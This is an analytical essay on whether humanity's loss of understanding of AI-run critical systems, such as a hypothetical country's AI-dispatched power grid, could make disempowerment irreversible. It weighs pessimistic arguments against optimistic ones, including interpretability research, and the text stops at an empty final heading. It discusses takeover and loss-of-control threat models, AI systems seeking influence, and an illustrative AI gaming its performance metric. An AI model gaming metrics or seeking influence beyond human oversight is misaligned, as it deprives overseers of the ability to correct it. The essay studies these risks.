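# Loss of Human Comprehension as a Point of No Return in AI Disempowerment

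## What it means to stop understanding a system, and to be unable to recover

Every modern society depends on critical systems, such as electricity supply, payments and food distribution, that would soon cause serious harm if they stopped. As artificial intelligence (AI) takes over more of the work of running them, some writers on AI risk fear a point of no return. They argue that once nobody understands such a system, nobody can take back control of it. If that happened across enough systems, people in general would lose real influence over the arrangements that shape their lives, which these writers call disempowerment.

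The worry about lost comprehension is one strand in the literature on gradual disempowerment. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could gradually weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden takeover, until the loss was effectively irreversible. They argue this would happen mainly because institutions would stop needing human work and thought, and so lose their reason to serve people. They discuss lost understanding more briefly, citing the AI researcher Paul Christiano on AI labour too fast, large and complex for people to oversee. Other works place the same worry under "passive" loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes this as people delegating important decisions out of competitive pressure or trust, after which the decisions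 become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions the passive case in a footnote, and its chapter covers the active case, where an AI system undermines oversight. The claim that lost comprehension is itself the point of no return is therefore narrower than most of the related writing.

### A grid that no engineer can explain

An invented country can make these terms concrete. Its AI runs electricity dispatch, deciding from moment to moment how much each power station produces. NESO's *What does the Electricity National Control Centre do?* explains that control-room staff in Great Britain forecast demand, take price offers from generators every half hour, instruct them for the next thirty minutes, and hold reserve in case a large plant fails. If supply and demand don't match, the frequency of the current moves away from 50 hertz. Machines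 already do much of this work. Dispatchers at PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, use algorithms that calculate the state of the grid within a minute, faster than any person could. The US Department of Energy notes that automatic control typically makes the continuous fine adjustments.

Suppose that in the invented country of Lorania, the grid company goes much further. Over twenty years it hands the whole job to an AI system, which it retrains every few months on fresh data. Power cuts become rarer and bills fall. The dispatchers who once did the work retire, and the company does not replace them. The remaining staff can start the system, read its screens and relay its instructions. But when the system orders a gas plant in the north to stand ready on a mild evening, no engineer in the country can explain why. The energy minister has the legal right to switch the system off,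 but might not dare to use it.

### Grades of comprehension, and who holds it

Comprehension, in the sense relevant to Lorania, is the ability of some reachable group of people to explain a system's behaviour, find its faults and change it with predictable results. This ability is know-how, so someone who would know exactly what to change has comprehension even if they can't get access to the system.

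Understanding of a system comes in grades. The Loranian staff have the lowest, which is enough to operate the system on an ordinary day. Diagnosis and repair require more. If the AI doubles its reserve one winter and bills jump, someone has to work out whether that is a fault or a sensible response to something in the weather data and, if it is a fault, fix it without causing another. Rebuilding the system, which means producing a working replacement, requires still more.

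A team can reach one of the higher grades without reaching those below it. A Loranian team with the old training recipe and enough computers could perhaps produce a fresh copy of the AI and still understand no more about the gas plant in the north, so it would have rebuilt the system without being able to diagnose it. Building a dispatch system that engineers can follow, probably with plainer software and many more staff, is a different project, and it is closer to what people mean by taking a system back. Being able to operate a system is not enough for comprehension as defined above, since a person can run a machine for years without being able to explain it.

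One engineer might understand the whole system, or a team might understand it jointly. Understanding might also be distributed among people in different firms and countries who have never met, none of whom grasps the whole. The word "reachable" matters in the definition because of cases like this. Former dispatchers who have moved abroad can help Lorania only if someone can find them and get them working together in time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) makes a similar distinction for control, which it examines separately for individuals, coordinated groups and humanity. It adds that one party can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it, so a statement that "we" have lost control is incomplete until someone specifies who "we" are.

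### Comprehension without control, and the reverse

Effective control is the practical ability to change, replace or stop a system with bearable consequences. A legal right to do so is not enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), an analysis of failure modes, describes an organisation that keeps legal authority over an AI-run process and physical access to it, but still struggles to intervene because it has no workable alternative. The Loranian minister is in the same position.

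Comprehension is one of several things that support effective control. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, the capacity to intervene depends on whether people can locate the troublesome process, observe it and isolate its parts, whether they have the authority to act, how much else relies on the process, and whether an independent fallback exists. A set of old power stations with crews who could run a reduced grid by telephone would give the minister more control, even if nobody learned anything about the AI. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) also distinguishes comprehension from control. It uses comprehension to mean the human ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do, and control to mean the ability to keep or regain hold of a situation, especially when comprehension has failed. Its examples of control include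 shutting a machine down and dismantling it.

The Iberian blackout of 2025 comes close to an example of control without comprehension. The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), reported that every substation on the transmission grid was live again by 4:00 the next morning and that 99.95% of demand was restored by 7:00. Nobody could yet fully explain the collapse. ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, set up an expert panel on 12 May. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the panel's 49 members published their final report, with the root causes, on 20 March 2026, almost eleven months after the collapse. They found many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and a cascade of generators disconnecting. The engineers who restarted the grid did so without a diagnosis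 of this failure, but they knew how to restore a dead network and could draw on the whole of power engineering.

Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency deposits so that outsiders cannot easily trace them, is a system that people understand but cannot control. It runs on smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The code is open, so a competent programmer can explain it, look for faults, alter a copy and predict what the altered copy will do, but nobody can alter the original. According to the appeals-court ruling quoted in Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024), more than a thousand volunteers took part in a procedure that irrevocably removed the option to update or remove it. The US Treasury had imposed sanctions on the service for allegedly helping money launderers, including North Korea's. Greenberg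 Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024) summarises the court's decision of 26 November 2024 against the Treasury, which held that code which nobody can own, and from which nobody can exclude others, is not property under the relevant law. The contracts kept running despite the sanctions. No country depends on Tornado Cash for its food or electricity, so the case shows how people can be unable to stop a system, but not what would happen if they had to do without one they relied on.

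Chin and colleagues use a broader notion of control: the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can have this kind of control without commanding the AI, but they must also be able to reset their goals. Suppose the Loranian parliament votes that hospitals must come before factories in a shortage. If nobody can make the dispatch system follow the new rule, or check that it does, Lorania has rather little control over its electricity, even if the supply is reliable.

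### Slopes, thresholds and hysteresis

Human understanding of a system could decline steadily, with no threshold to watch for. If Lorania began with 300 dispatchers and each retirement added one week to the time needed to restore human dispatch, the two-hundredth retirement would matter as much as the first.

The comprehension threshold is the supposed level of lost understanding beyond which people cannot regain effective control. Whether any such level exists is disputed. Suppose, for example, that novices can learn dispatch only from working dispatchers, and that a training shift needs ten of them. A fall from 300 dispatchers to ten makes recovery slower and more expensive, but losing one more makes it impossible, at least by that route.

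A middle case is a smooth curve with a steep stretch. Sienicki and Sienicki illustrate it with the logistic function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), where u adds up the factors that contribute to a danger together with their interactions, and σ is a score between 0 and 1. Moving u from −6 to −4 raises the score from about 0.002 to 0.02, which hardly anyone would notice. Moving it the same distance from −1 to 1 raises the score from 0.27 to 0.73. The score never jumps, but a country on the steep stretch would have nearly as little warning as if it did. Sienicki and Sienicki have not fitted the equation to data, and they state that no uncalibrated score can show that anyone has crossed an existential threshold.

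*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold" for a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work. Before the threshold, institutions can still gather the resources to rebuild human expertise. After it, rebuilding would still be possible in principle, but it would take such a large and prolonged investment that no institution could rationally choose it over the AGI systems already in place. Where the threshold falls depends on how fast AI progresses, how deeply institutions delegate to it, and how the losses are distributed across an institution's layers.

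A system shows hysteresis if it does not return to its earlier state when the cause of a change goes away. A bent paperclip, for example, stays bent after you let go. Ice shows almost no hysteresis, since it melts when the temperature rises past zero and freezes again when the temperature falls back. In Lorania the cause is reliance on the AI. When reliance was rising and the AI handled half of all dispatch decisions, 150 people still knew the job. If the grid company later cut the AI's share back to half, there would no longer be 150 people who knew it. The country's level of skill would therefore be quite different at the same level of reliance, depending on whether reliance had been rising or falling.

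Hysteresis therefore means that removing the cause is not enough to undo a change, but it doesn't rule out recovery. Anyone can straighten a bent paperclip with a little force in the other direction. To recover, Lorania would need schools, salaries and years of practice on a grid that people were willing to let novices run.

### Degrees of irreversibility

People arguing about AI often use "irreversible" for at least three different situations without distinguishing them: recovery may be costly, too slow to prevent the harm, or impossible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups the first and last together when it describes severe scenarios in which regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) separates them by grading events on severity and persistence. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage but can still be contained, perhaps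 at great cost, while "strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the example. A third category, "deviation", covers events too minor or too brief for a national risk register.

Neither work covers recovery that comes too late in much detail, though for critical systems that may be the degree that matters most. Whether recovery comes in time depends on how quickly the failure unfolds and how long the repair takes. The timeline of the Iberian blackout in ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) puts the first of three major losses of generation at 12:32:57. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds later, every alternating-current line from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected. Operators had spare equipment that would have helped to hold the voltage down, but staff had to switch it in by hand and there was no time. Nobody can pause a grid in that state to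 study it. Restoring power took less than a day because operators could restart the grid without waiting for a diagnosis. If Lorania's dispatch had failed in a way that nobody could get round without first explaining it, a successful eleven-month investigation would still have allowed the grid to recover, but far too late to prevent irreversible harm to people who depended on the hospitals and water pumps.

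Critch and Krueger also note that some technologies, once deployed, bring changes that humanity can neither stop nor reverse but can perhaps still steer. If Lorania could never return to human dispatch, it might still have some say over the goals its AI pursued when dispatching.

Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent human disempowerment as the permanent loss of both humanity's meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic means of restoring it. People might remain numerous and prosperous throughout. Dependence on AI, temporary delegation and a temporary loss of control do not meet the definition. Lost comprehension is not enough by itself either, because in their account people can have meaningful influence without anyone understanding every component of an infrastructure. They must be able, through suitable institutions, to shape the important objectives,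 challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates.

Sienicki and Sienicki use two quantities to separate the present state from the prospects. H is how much effective influence people have at a given time, from 0 for none to 1 for strong. Q is the probability, given some hazardous process, that people avoid losing their influence permanently. Lorania's H could be close to zero during a decade in which its Q was high, for example because a neighbouring country still trained dispatchers and was willing to lend them. Sienicki and Sienicki offer no way to measure either quantity, so the distinction helps keep claims about the present separate from claims about the prospects but cannot settle any actual case.

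The test also requires anyone who calls the loss permanent to explain what would keep each realistic route to recovery closed. If no Loranian has relearned dispatch after thirty years, Sienicki and Sienicki would have an assessor report only non-recovery within thirty years, since it is possible that nobody tried. The weak spot in the definition is the word "realistic". If Lorania could recover by spending a tenth of its national income for a generation, the definition does not settle whether that route counts as realistic.

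## The case that lost understanding cannot be regained

Several writers have given reasons why a country like Lorania might never recover its grasp of a system once its experts had gone. None of them sets out the whole case. The full argument is a reconstruction from their separate works, and it has five premises:

1. People cannot switch off the critical systems without grave harm.
2. No reachable group of people can explain the systems or alter them safely.
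3. The tools, records and teachers that people would need in order to relearn the systems now work only through the systems themselves.
4. The human experts have gone, and the institutions that trained them have decayed.
5. Competition punishes any company or country that stops to relearn.

The conclusion is that people cannot regain effective control.

The first premise rules out stopping a system to study it or to start again with a simpler one. Neither the third nor the fourth is enough without the other. If a few old dispatchers with paper manuals still lived in Lorania, they could train apprentices even if every digital record ran through the AI, and if someone had kept a good simulator that worked without the AI, apprentices could practise on it even if every dispatcher had died. The premise about competition is meant to rule out the remaining route, in which Lorania leaves the AI running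 and spends decades working the subject out again alongside it.

All five premises are matters of degree, and weaker versions support only a weaker conclusion. If competition makes relearning difficult but still possible, the argument shows only that recovery would be difficult.

### Systems that people cannot switch off

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on advanced AI and national security, gives the clearest statement of the first premise. A short passage describes how people could lose control without any AI seizing it. In this scenario, AI systems start by writing emails, go on to manage projects and departments, and end up running supply chains too large for any person to manage. At each stage, AI speeds up work and companies need more AI to keep up. Eventually nobody can remove AI from essential infrastructure and markets without risking a collapse.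 The paper compares this to power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense harm.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) reproduces an older passage which predicts that people would drift into dependence on machines, because machines made better decisions, until they had "no practical choice but to accept all of the machines' decisions". This would happen without people deliberately handing over power or machines taking it from them.

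During Paul Christiano's talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), an audience member pointed out that societies already cannot do without some systems. If the power grid went down today, the questioner said, a large fraction of humanity would die. Christiano agreed that this was plausible, but he thought people would probably be all right if every system trained with deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, turned against them at once. He was speaking in February 2023 and expected this to become less true as AI spread.

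The first premise can easily obscure the difference between losing electricity and losing the AI that manages it. If the Loranian minister turned off the dispatch AI, the country would still have its power stations and would lack only the decisions about which of them to run. That might cause a blackout within minutes, but the premise holds only if no cruder fallback, such as simple software or crews working by telephone, can take over in time.

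### Repairs that become too hard

Christiano is also the main source for the second premise. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, from goals that are much harder to measure, such as reducing actual crime. Machine learning is very good at finding, by trial and error, whatever raises a measurable score. For a while, people would notice when raising a score no longer served the real aim, and they would pick a better score. As the system grew more complex, this would become too hard for human reasoning to do directly, so people would leave the corrections to trial and error too, again guided by something easy to measure.

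Lorania's grid company might score its AI on minutes of lost supply per household. The AI could then improve its score by lowering the voltage across a district on a cold evening, which would avoid a power cut but leave heaters lukewarm and make motors overheat. An engineer would notice and add a penalty for low voltage. After some years and forty penalties, nobody could predict what another would do, so the company would train a second AI to set the penalties and score that one on customer complaints. The engineers could still change the system, but they would no longer understand it, because they couldn't predict the results.

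In the later talk, Christiano pictured a world where AI systems write most code, run factories and investment firms, and make most trades, while very few people understand the most important domains. People who cannot follow an AI's reasoning have to judge it by its results, so they train it on results. They also come to rely on AI systems to catch bad behaviour by other AI systems. Christiano did not think any of this was necessarily bad. Most people already have no idea how an Amazon warehouse works but trust that somebody does, whereas in this world nobody would. Christiano saw danger if the AI systems then turned out to want to disempower people, and so treated the loss of understanding as the condition in which a catastrophe could happen rather than as a catastrophe in itself.

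Kulveit and colleagues extend the second premise from machines to institutions. If AI systems did most of the drafting and interpreting of laws, they might produce rules that citizens could not follow without AI help. Financial markets might move too fast for people to take part in or regulate. These are scenarios rather than findings, but they extend the argument to the institutions that would have to organize a recovery. A Loranian government that could not understand its own electricity regulations, for example, would have trouble ordering anyone to relearn dispatch.

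### How a chain of teaching could break

Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who wrote *Human Compatible* (2019), gives the most developed account of why experts would disappear. He calls the problem enfeeblement. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, summarises it as people gradually losing the knowledge and know-how they need to maintain their civilisation, until they become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines".

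Russell argues that until now a civilisation could run only on knowledge in human heads, so every generation has had to teach the next. A manual on sanitation does nothing until someone reads it and fixes the pipes. Russell estimates the total effort at about a trillion person-years, since a little over 100 billion people have ever lived and each spent roughly ten years learning. AI systems that can act on knowledge themselves would, for the first time, make this effort unnecessary. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell says people made the effort because they had to, and suspects that learning could decay very rapidly once it lost its practical purpose, unless people took steps to prevent it. He recommends E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which a machine looks after everyone and almost nobody has anything purposeful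 left to do.

The figure of a trillion person-years is a poor guide to how much work recovery would take, because it covers all of history and most of those years were spent relearning what the previous generation already knew. Restoring knowledge that one generation failed to pass on would take far less work. If Lorania needed 300 dispatchers and each took three years to train, the training would take 900 person-years. The hard part would be finding someone to teach the first dispatchers.

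Kulveit and colleagues add that the decay could start before the AI systems arrive, which they call anticipatory disinvestment. A Loranian school-leaver who hears that AI will run the grid within ten years chooses another career. The university sees applications fall and closes the course. The grid company then runs short of dispatchers and brings the AI in sooner, so expecting the change helps to bring it about. They also point out that a human expert takes years to train and cannot be copied, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing. This account of the incentives is persuasive, but it leaves open how fast skills would decline and whether a shortage would raise wages enough to draw people back.

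Hendrycks and colleagues tie the loss of skill directly to control, writing that people "lose the skills needed to reassert command", but they give the point half a sentence and cite no study for it. Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Position*, a paper on what they call "AI Lock-In", come closer to combining the first and fourth premises. They argue that heavy reliance on AI erodes people's skills and their capacity to function independently, and leaves societies exposed if the AI becomes unavailable. They think this process has already begun and that people should act before the dependence becomes "entrenched and irreversible". Even if people should act early, recovery might still be possible later, though harder.

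Rousse considers it more dangerous for people to stop caring than to suffer the loss Russell worries about most. Caring here means a set of skills that need practice. One of them is coordinating commitments, which involves making requests and promises, repairing breakdowns, and holding one another to account. If AI agents do all the scheduling and negotiating, people lose the chance to practise it. Lorania might then still have its old textbooks but nobody with the skill or desire to found a dispatch school and keep it going for ten years. That would make institutional decay much harder to reverse. This is a philosophical argument, and Rousse offers no measurements of such a decline.

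### When the lessons run through the machine

The third of the five premises has the least support in these works. Kulveit and colleagues write that official decisions made by AI may be too complex for meaningful human review, and that any review may depend on more AI. Christiano observes that someone who deploys an AI system today often has to understand it quite well, and expects AI to take over that job too, which would remove one of the main occasions for learning. Neither work discusses archives, textbooks or teachers. The premise extends their point about oversight to education.

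Suppose Lorania's only grid simulator is a component of the dispatch AI. Twenty years of operating records are in a format that only the AI can summarise, and the only remaining course for apprentices is taught by an AI tutor built on the same model. A Loranian would then need the dispatch AI to learn dispatch, which is a case of bootstrapping dependence. This wouldn't make relearning impossible by itself, and the tutor might even be the best teacher the country had ever had. The dependence blocks recovery only if the AI is unavailable when people need it, for instance after a failure, or if its lessons are unreliable and nobody can check them.

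### The price of stopping

The fifth premise has the widest support. In *What failure looks like*, some states slow AI down and then fall behind economically and militarily. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an army without AI would be outmatched, so a government that removed AI from its army would endanger the country. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to lose to companies that do not. They also argue that the more value a legal limit on AI sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. If only some countries held back, the most powerful economies could be the ones where people had the least influence.

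For one system in one country, though, the premise looks weak. A grid company is usually a monopoly, so no rival would take its customers while it trained dispatchers. Suppose Lorania has ten million people and pays 300 trainees and teachers $100,000 a year each. That costs $30 million a year, or three dollars per person, which is too little to weaken any country's position in the world. Competition would begin to matter if training meant running the grid less efficiently, because Lorania's factories would then pay more for power than their foreign rivals. It would matter much more if the country had to relearn payments, food logistics and a hundred other systems at the same time.

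The premise is also about what people would choose to do rather than what they could do. If every country agreed to relearn together, the penalty would mostly disappear. Kulveit and colleagues think limits on AI would need this kind of international coordination, and they expect the pressures against it to grow.

### Spirals, and whether anyone would notice the threshold

The premises can reinforce one another. As Lorania's dispatchers retire, the grid company gets worse at checking the AI. The checks then catch fewer problems and look like a waste of money, so the company cuts them and lets more dispatchers go. Some writers on existential risk call this kind of loop a disempowerment spiral, in which a threat weakens people's capacity to respond to it. Organised crime can take over a city this way, by intimidating witnesses and corrupting the police, so that each success makes the next one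 easier. People may lose the ability to work out what is wrong, to act on it, or to coordinate a response.

A spiral can pass a critical threshold long before things are at their worst, and people can rarely identify the moment when it happens. For example, a business may lose too many key employees to preserve a healthy culture while it still has plenty of customers. Outside help, such as dispatchers on loan from a neighbouring country, can sometimes break a spiral, but humanity as a whole has no outside help to call on. The argument is therefore much stronger at that scale, but it also assumes much more, since the experts would have to be gone everywhere.

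Not all the writers who supply the premises believe in a threshold of lost comprehension. *What failure looks like* raises the possibility that there may be no discrete point at which a consensus forms that things have gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a while, and sensible observers would disagree about whether the situation was bad. A threshold could still exist without anyone recognising it. Later in the essay, Christiano describes a point beyond which people could not recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems go wrong together. But that failure is unrecoverable mainly because people depend on the machines and because AI systems seek influence for themselves, with human ignorance playing a smaller part.

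Kulveit and colleagues argue that disempowerment becomes irreversible mainly because institutions no longer need people as workers, taxpayers or soldiers. On this account, Loranian engineers could understand the dispatch AI perfectly and still be ignored, because the state had no reason to listen to them. Conversely, a government that had lost all understanding of its grid but still depended on its citizens' taxes and votes might have a strong motive to pay for relearning how the grid works.

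A related dispute is whether lost comprehension could make any outcome permanent without a hostile AI. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) proposes several ways in which the slower of Christiano's two scenarios could become permanent, including dependence on the systems and opposition to reform. One reader objected that none of them would plausibly lead to an existential catastrophe unless the AI was also seeking power. The reader cited YouTube's recommendation algorithm, which at first maximised clicks and which the company later changed to learn from human feedback. The example is fair, but it doesn't show that people could repair a system that met the first two premises, because YouTube's engineers still understood enough to make the change and society could have survived a week of bad recommendations.

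### Evidence that could test the premises

Cases from outside AI can test most of the argument, because people have lost and relearned difficult things before. Finance after 2008 tests the first two premises, because regulators had to regain their understanding of markets they could not simply close. It also bears on competition, since the firms they supervised had strong reasons not to slow down. Two other kinds of evidence bear only on the second premise. One is evidence on whether anyone ever understood such systems as a whole, because if nobody did, less has been lost than it seems. The other is evidence on whether people can keep up with a system that keeps changing while they study it.

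The history of computing is the most direct test of the third premise, because programmers have long used computers and software to build the next computers and software. Studies of how skills fade and return when machines do the work test the fourth, and formal models of human expertise can show the conditions under which a gradual decline would become a threshold. Lost techniques that later societies recovered test both premises, since the people who recovered them had no living teachers and often had poor records. The fall of the Bronze Age palaces in Greece, after which writing disappeared there for centuries, is a test case for losing institutions as well as experts. Maintaining standing reserves of expertise would directly challenge the fourth premise, and the cost of doing so would show how strong the fifth is.

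## The case that people can relearn or replace the systems

Between them, optimists about recovery give four separate reasons for hope, though several never explicitly discuss lost comprehension. The first is that people might resist before the last experts retire. The second is that humans may be able, in principle, to understand everything an AI does. The third is that machines are far easier to study than nature, which science has come to understand fairly well. The fourth is that a country can replace a system it does not understand with one that it does.

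### Societies that push back

Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual scenarios leave out the people who would fight back. The paper examines the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI add up until society collapses. The only feedback in either scenario makes the danger grow. With opposing feedback, people would resist harder as automation advanced. In Lorania, this might begin with a dispatchers' strike. A newspaper would then ask why nobody can explain the gas plant in the north, and an opposition party would promise to reopen the human control room.

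Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He grants that the direct impact of these attacks was often short-lived, but notes that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes it less likely that they will all lose control at once. This may be his most useful point about lost comprehension, because Lorania could borrow dispatchers from any neighbour that still had some.

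His charge is a little too broad, since Kulveit and colleagues do consider legal limits on AI. They expect those limits to erode, and they think a state with AI-run security forces could hold off a revolution. Jedlička concedes that governments may suppress a revolt and come out stronger, that people whose incomes depend on AI may defend it, and that societies may not escape this technological trap just because they escaped earlier ones. He accepts that people could still lose control permanently.

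Resistance would protect human understanding mostly by accident, when people defending their jobs also kept their skills in use. People protest about what hurts them, and in Lorania power cuts became rarer and bills fell, so only a few hundred dispatchers had an obvious grievance. A serious failure would make everyone angry, but by then the dispatchers might have been retired for ten years.

Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting, has a more basic complaint, that *What failure looks like* and *Gradual Disempowerment* are hand-wavy. He thinks they lack both clear steps leading to a loss of control and a clear model of the factors that matter most. He also thinks that in many possible futures, AI systems manage complexity better than people do and things go better. If some gap in the systems' judgment could lead to disaster, he expects that researchers could find a benchmark that tracks it.

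One commenter who replied to Gooen thought individuals had already lost much of their control over their lives to policies and procedures, so AI would only need to speed up an existing trend. Gooen asked for a measure that showed the decline. The commenter had looked for one for decades and found none satisfactory. The five premises in the previous section meet part of Gooen's request because they name the steps. But nobody has estimated how fast those steps happen, and without an estimate it is hard to say whether Lorania has five years left to act or fifty.

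### Nothing beyond people in principle

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that human beings are universal explainers, able to understand anything that anyone can explain. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes his answer to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers that if brains lack speed or memory, computers can make up the difference, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. As for the range of computations a brain can carry out, he holds that brains are already universal and, with enough time and memory, could carry out any computation that a computer can.

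That leaves the possibility that some things are beyond any person's understanding, even with unlimited help. Deutsch thinks that accepting this is akin to going back to magical explanations of the world, according to Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* In his view, people understand things by guessing at explanations, criticising them and replacing the bad ones, and this works on any subject. In a passage quoted in a *Book Review* of his work, he writes that artificial scientists will never use concepts that people are "inherently incapable of understanding". If he is right, a person could in principle understand the Loranian AI's reason for having a gas plant ready on a mild evening.

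Scientific American's objection that natural selection designed human brains for reproducing rather than for understanding black holes is weak by itself, since those brains have learned a great deal about black holes. Readers who discussed the passage in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* raised stronger objections. One argued that real brains have finite memory, so a limit on quantity becomes a limit on which ideas a person can hold. Another distinguished computing a result from understanding it. With an endless notebook and endless time, a person could work out an enormous number by following rules and still understand nothing about it. A Loranian who did all the AI's arithmetic by hand would likewise arrive at the order to the gas plant without learning any more about the reason for it.

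Comprehension, as defined earlier, needs more than the arithmetic. Deutsch would probably agree, since he cares most about explanations, and he would say that people can always find a shorter one. Perhaps they can, but he doesn't show how long it would take. Suppose the dispatch AI contains 100 billion adjustable numbers. An engineer who looked at one per second, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need almost 14,000 years to see them all. Nobody would study it that way, but people would have to find a quicker method.

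Deutsch's principle holds that a physical change "to be performed in a given time with given resources" is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. Relearning dispatch within fifty years could therefore be achievable even if relearning it within a week was not. So if Deutsch is right, his principle rules out only the strictest degree of irreversibility, in which recovery is impossible however long people try. Recovery could still be ruinously expensive, or come after the hospitals had run out of generator fuel.

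### Machines that people can open, copy and test

Engineers can copy an AI system and run the copy on the same data a thousand times, whereas meteorologists cannot rerun a storm. In Lorania, the engineers could give a copy the data from the evening of the unexplained order and change one item at a time, without affecting any customers. If the order disappears when they delete the forecast of high winds on the northern coast, they have learned something about the reason for it.

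People can also look inside a neural network, which is made of simple units called neurons. Each neuron does a little arithmetic and passes on a number, its activation. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper from the AI company Anthropic, points out that researchers can record every neuron at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test any input. No brain scientist can do that with a living person. Yet the paper argues that neurons are poor objects of study, because many of them respond to mixtures of unrelated things. In one image model, the same neuron responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks use the same neurons for unrelated concepts when they run short of neurons, and trained second models to separate the concepts.

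In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main function and about 7% have two related functions, while 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Responses that look like a jumble can often be explained by how the neuron developed. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

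Cammarata also retrained an old image model with ordinary improvements to its design. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the new version. The essay is presented as a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what one considers a single job.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer tests on one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of its expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they examined. Given only that description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, though comparing against random text made the task easier. The paper also reports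 that some neurons do have several unrelated functions.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, addresses the same question by examining what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. The researchers tested their ideas by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. One neuron in an open model adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to the fact, so a fact can be spread widely through a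 network and still be readable.

These results make the second premise of the pessimists' argument weaker than it looked in 2023, but there are several reasons not to rely on them too heavily. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token (a word or part of one) to limit the rise in error to 2.9%. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A larger model may therefore give an engineer much more to interpret, even if it needs a smaller share of its neurons.

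Even so, engineers might be able to get through the reading. Those figures imply that the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. If checking each neuron's description took ten minutes, 300 Loranian engineers working full time could check them all in under five months, although the grid company might have retrained the AI by then. Even if all the descriptions were correct, they would not explain how the neurons combine to produce an order to a gas plant.

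The choice of texts is also a concern. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the descriptions would hold for novel patterns, nonsense or malicious prompts, and notes that nobody outside the big laboratories knows whether the techniques work on those laboratories' unpublished designs. Power grid engineers most need an explanation when something happens that was not in the data. None of these studies examined a system that runs a power grid or anything like one.

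Researchers can also think they understand a network when they don't. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a scan of a dead salmon in which a standard statistical analysis appeared to show brain activity related to human emotions. They warn that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations of networks that contain only random numbers and have learned nothing, so researchers need to test an explanation against rival ones. They can do this, for example, by predicting when a neuron will fire, or by switching it off and observing the result.

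The last part of comprehension, changing a system with predictable results, has perhaps the weakest support. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models, an encouraging result for finding faults. They also examined models that other researchers had tried to make forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A Loranian engineer who tried to remove a bad habit from the dispatch AI could also end up only hiding it, and might not find out until the habit came back.

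### Replacing a system without understanding it

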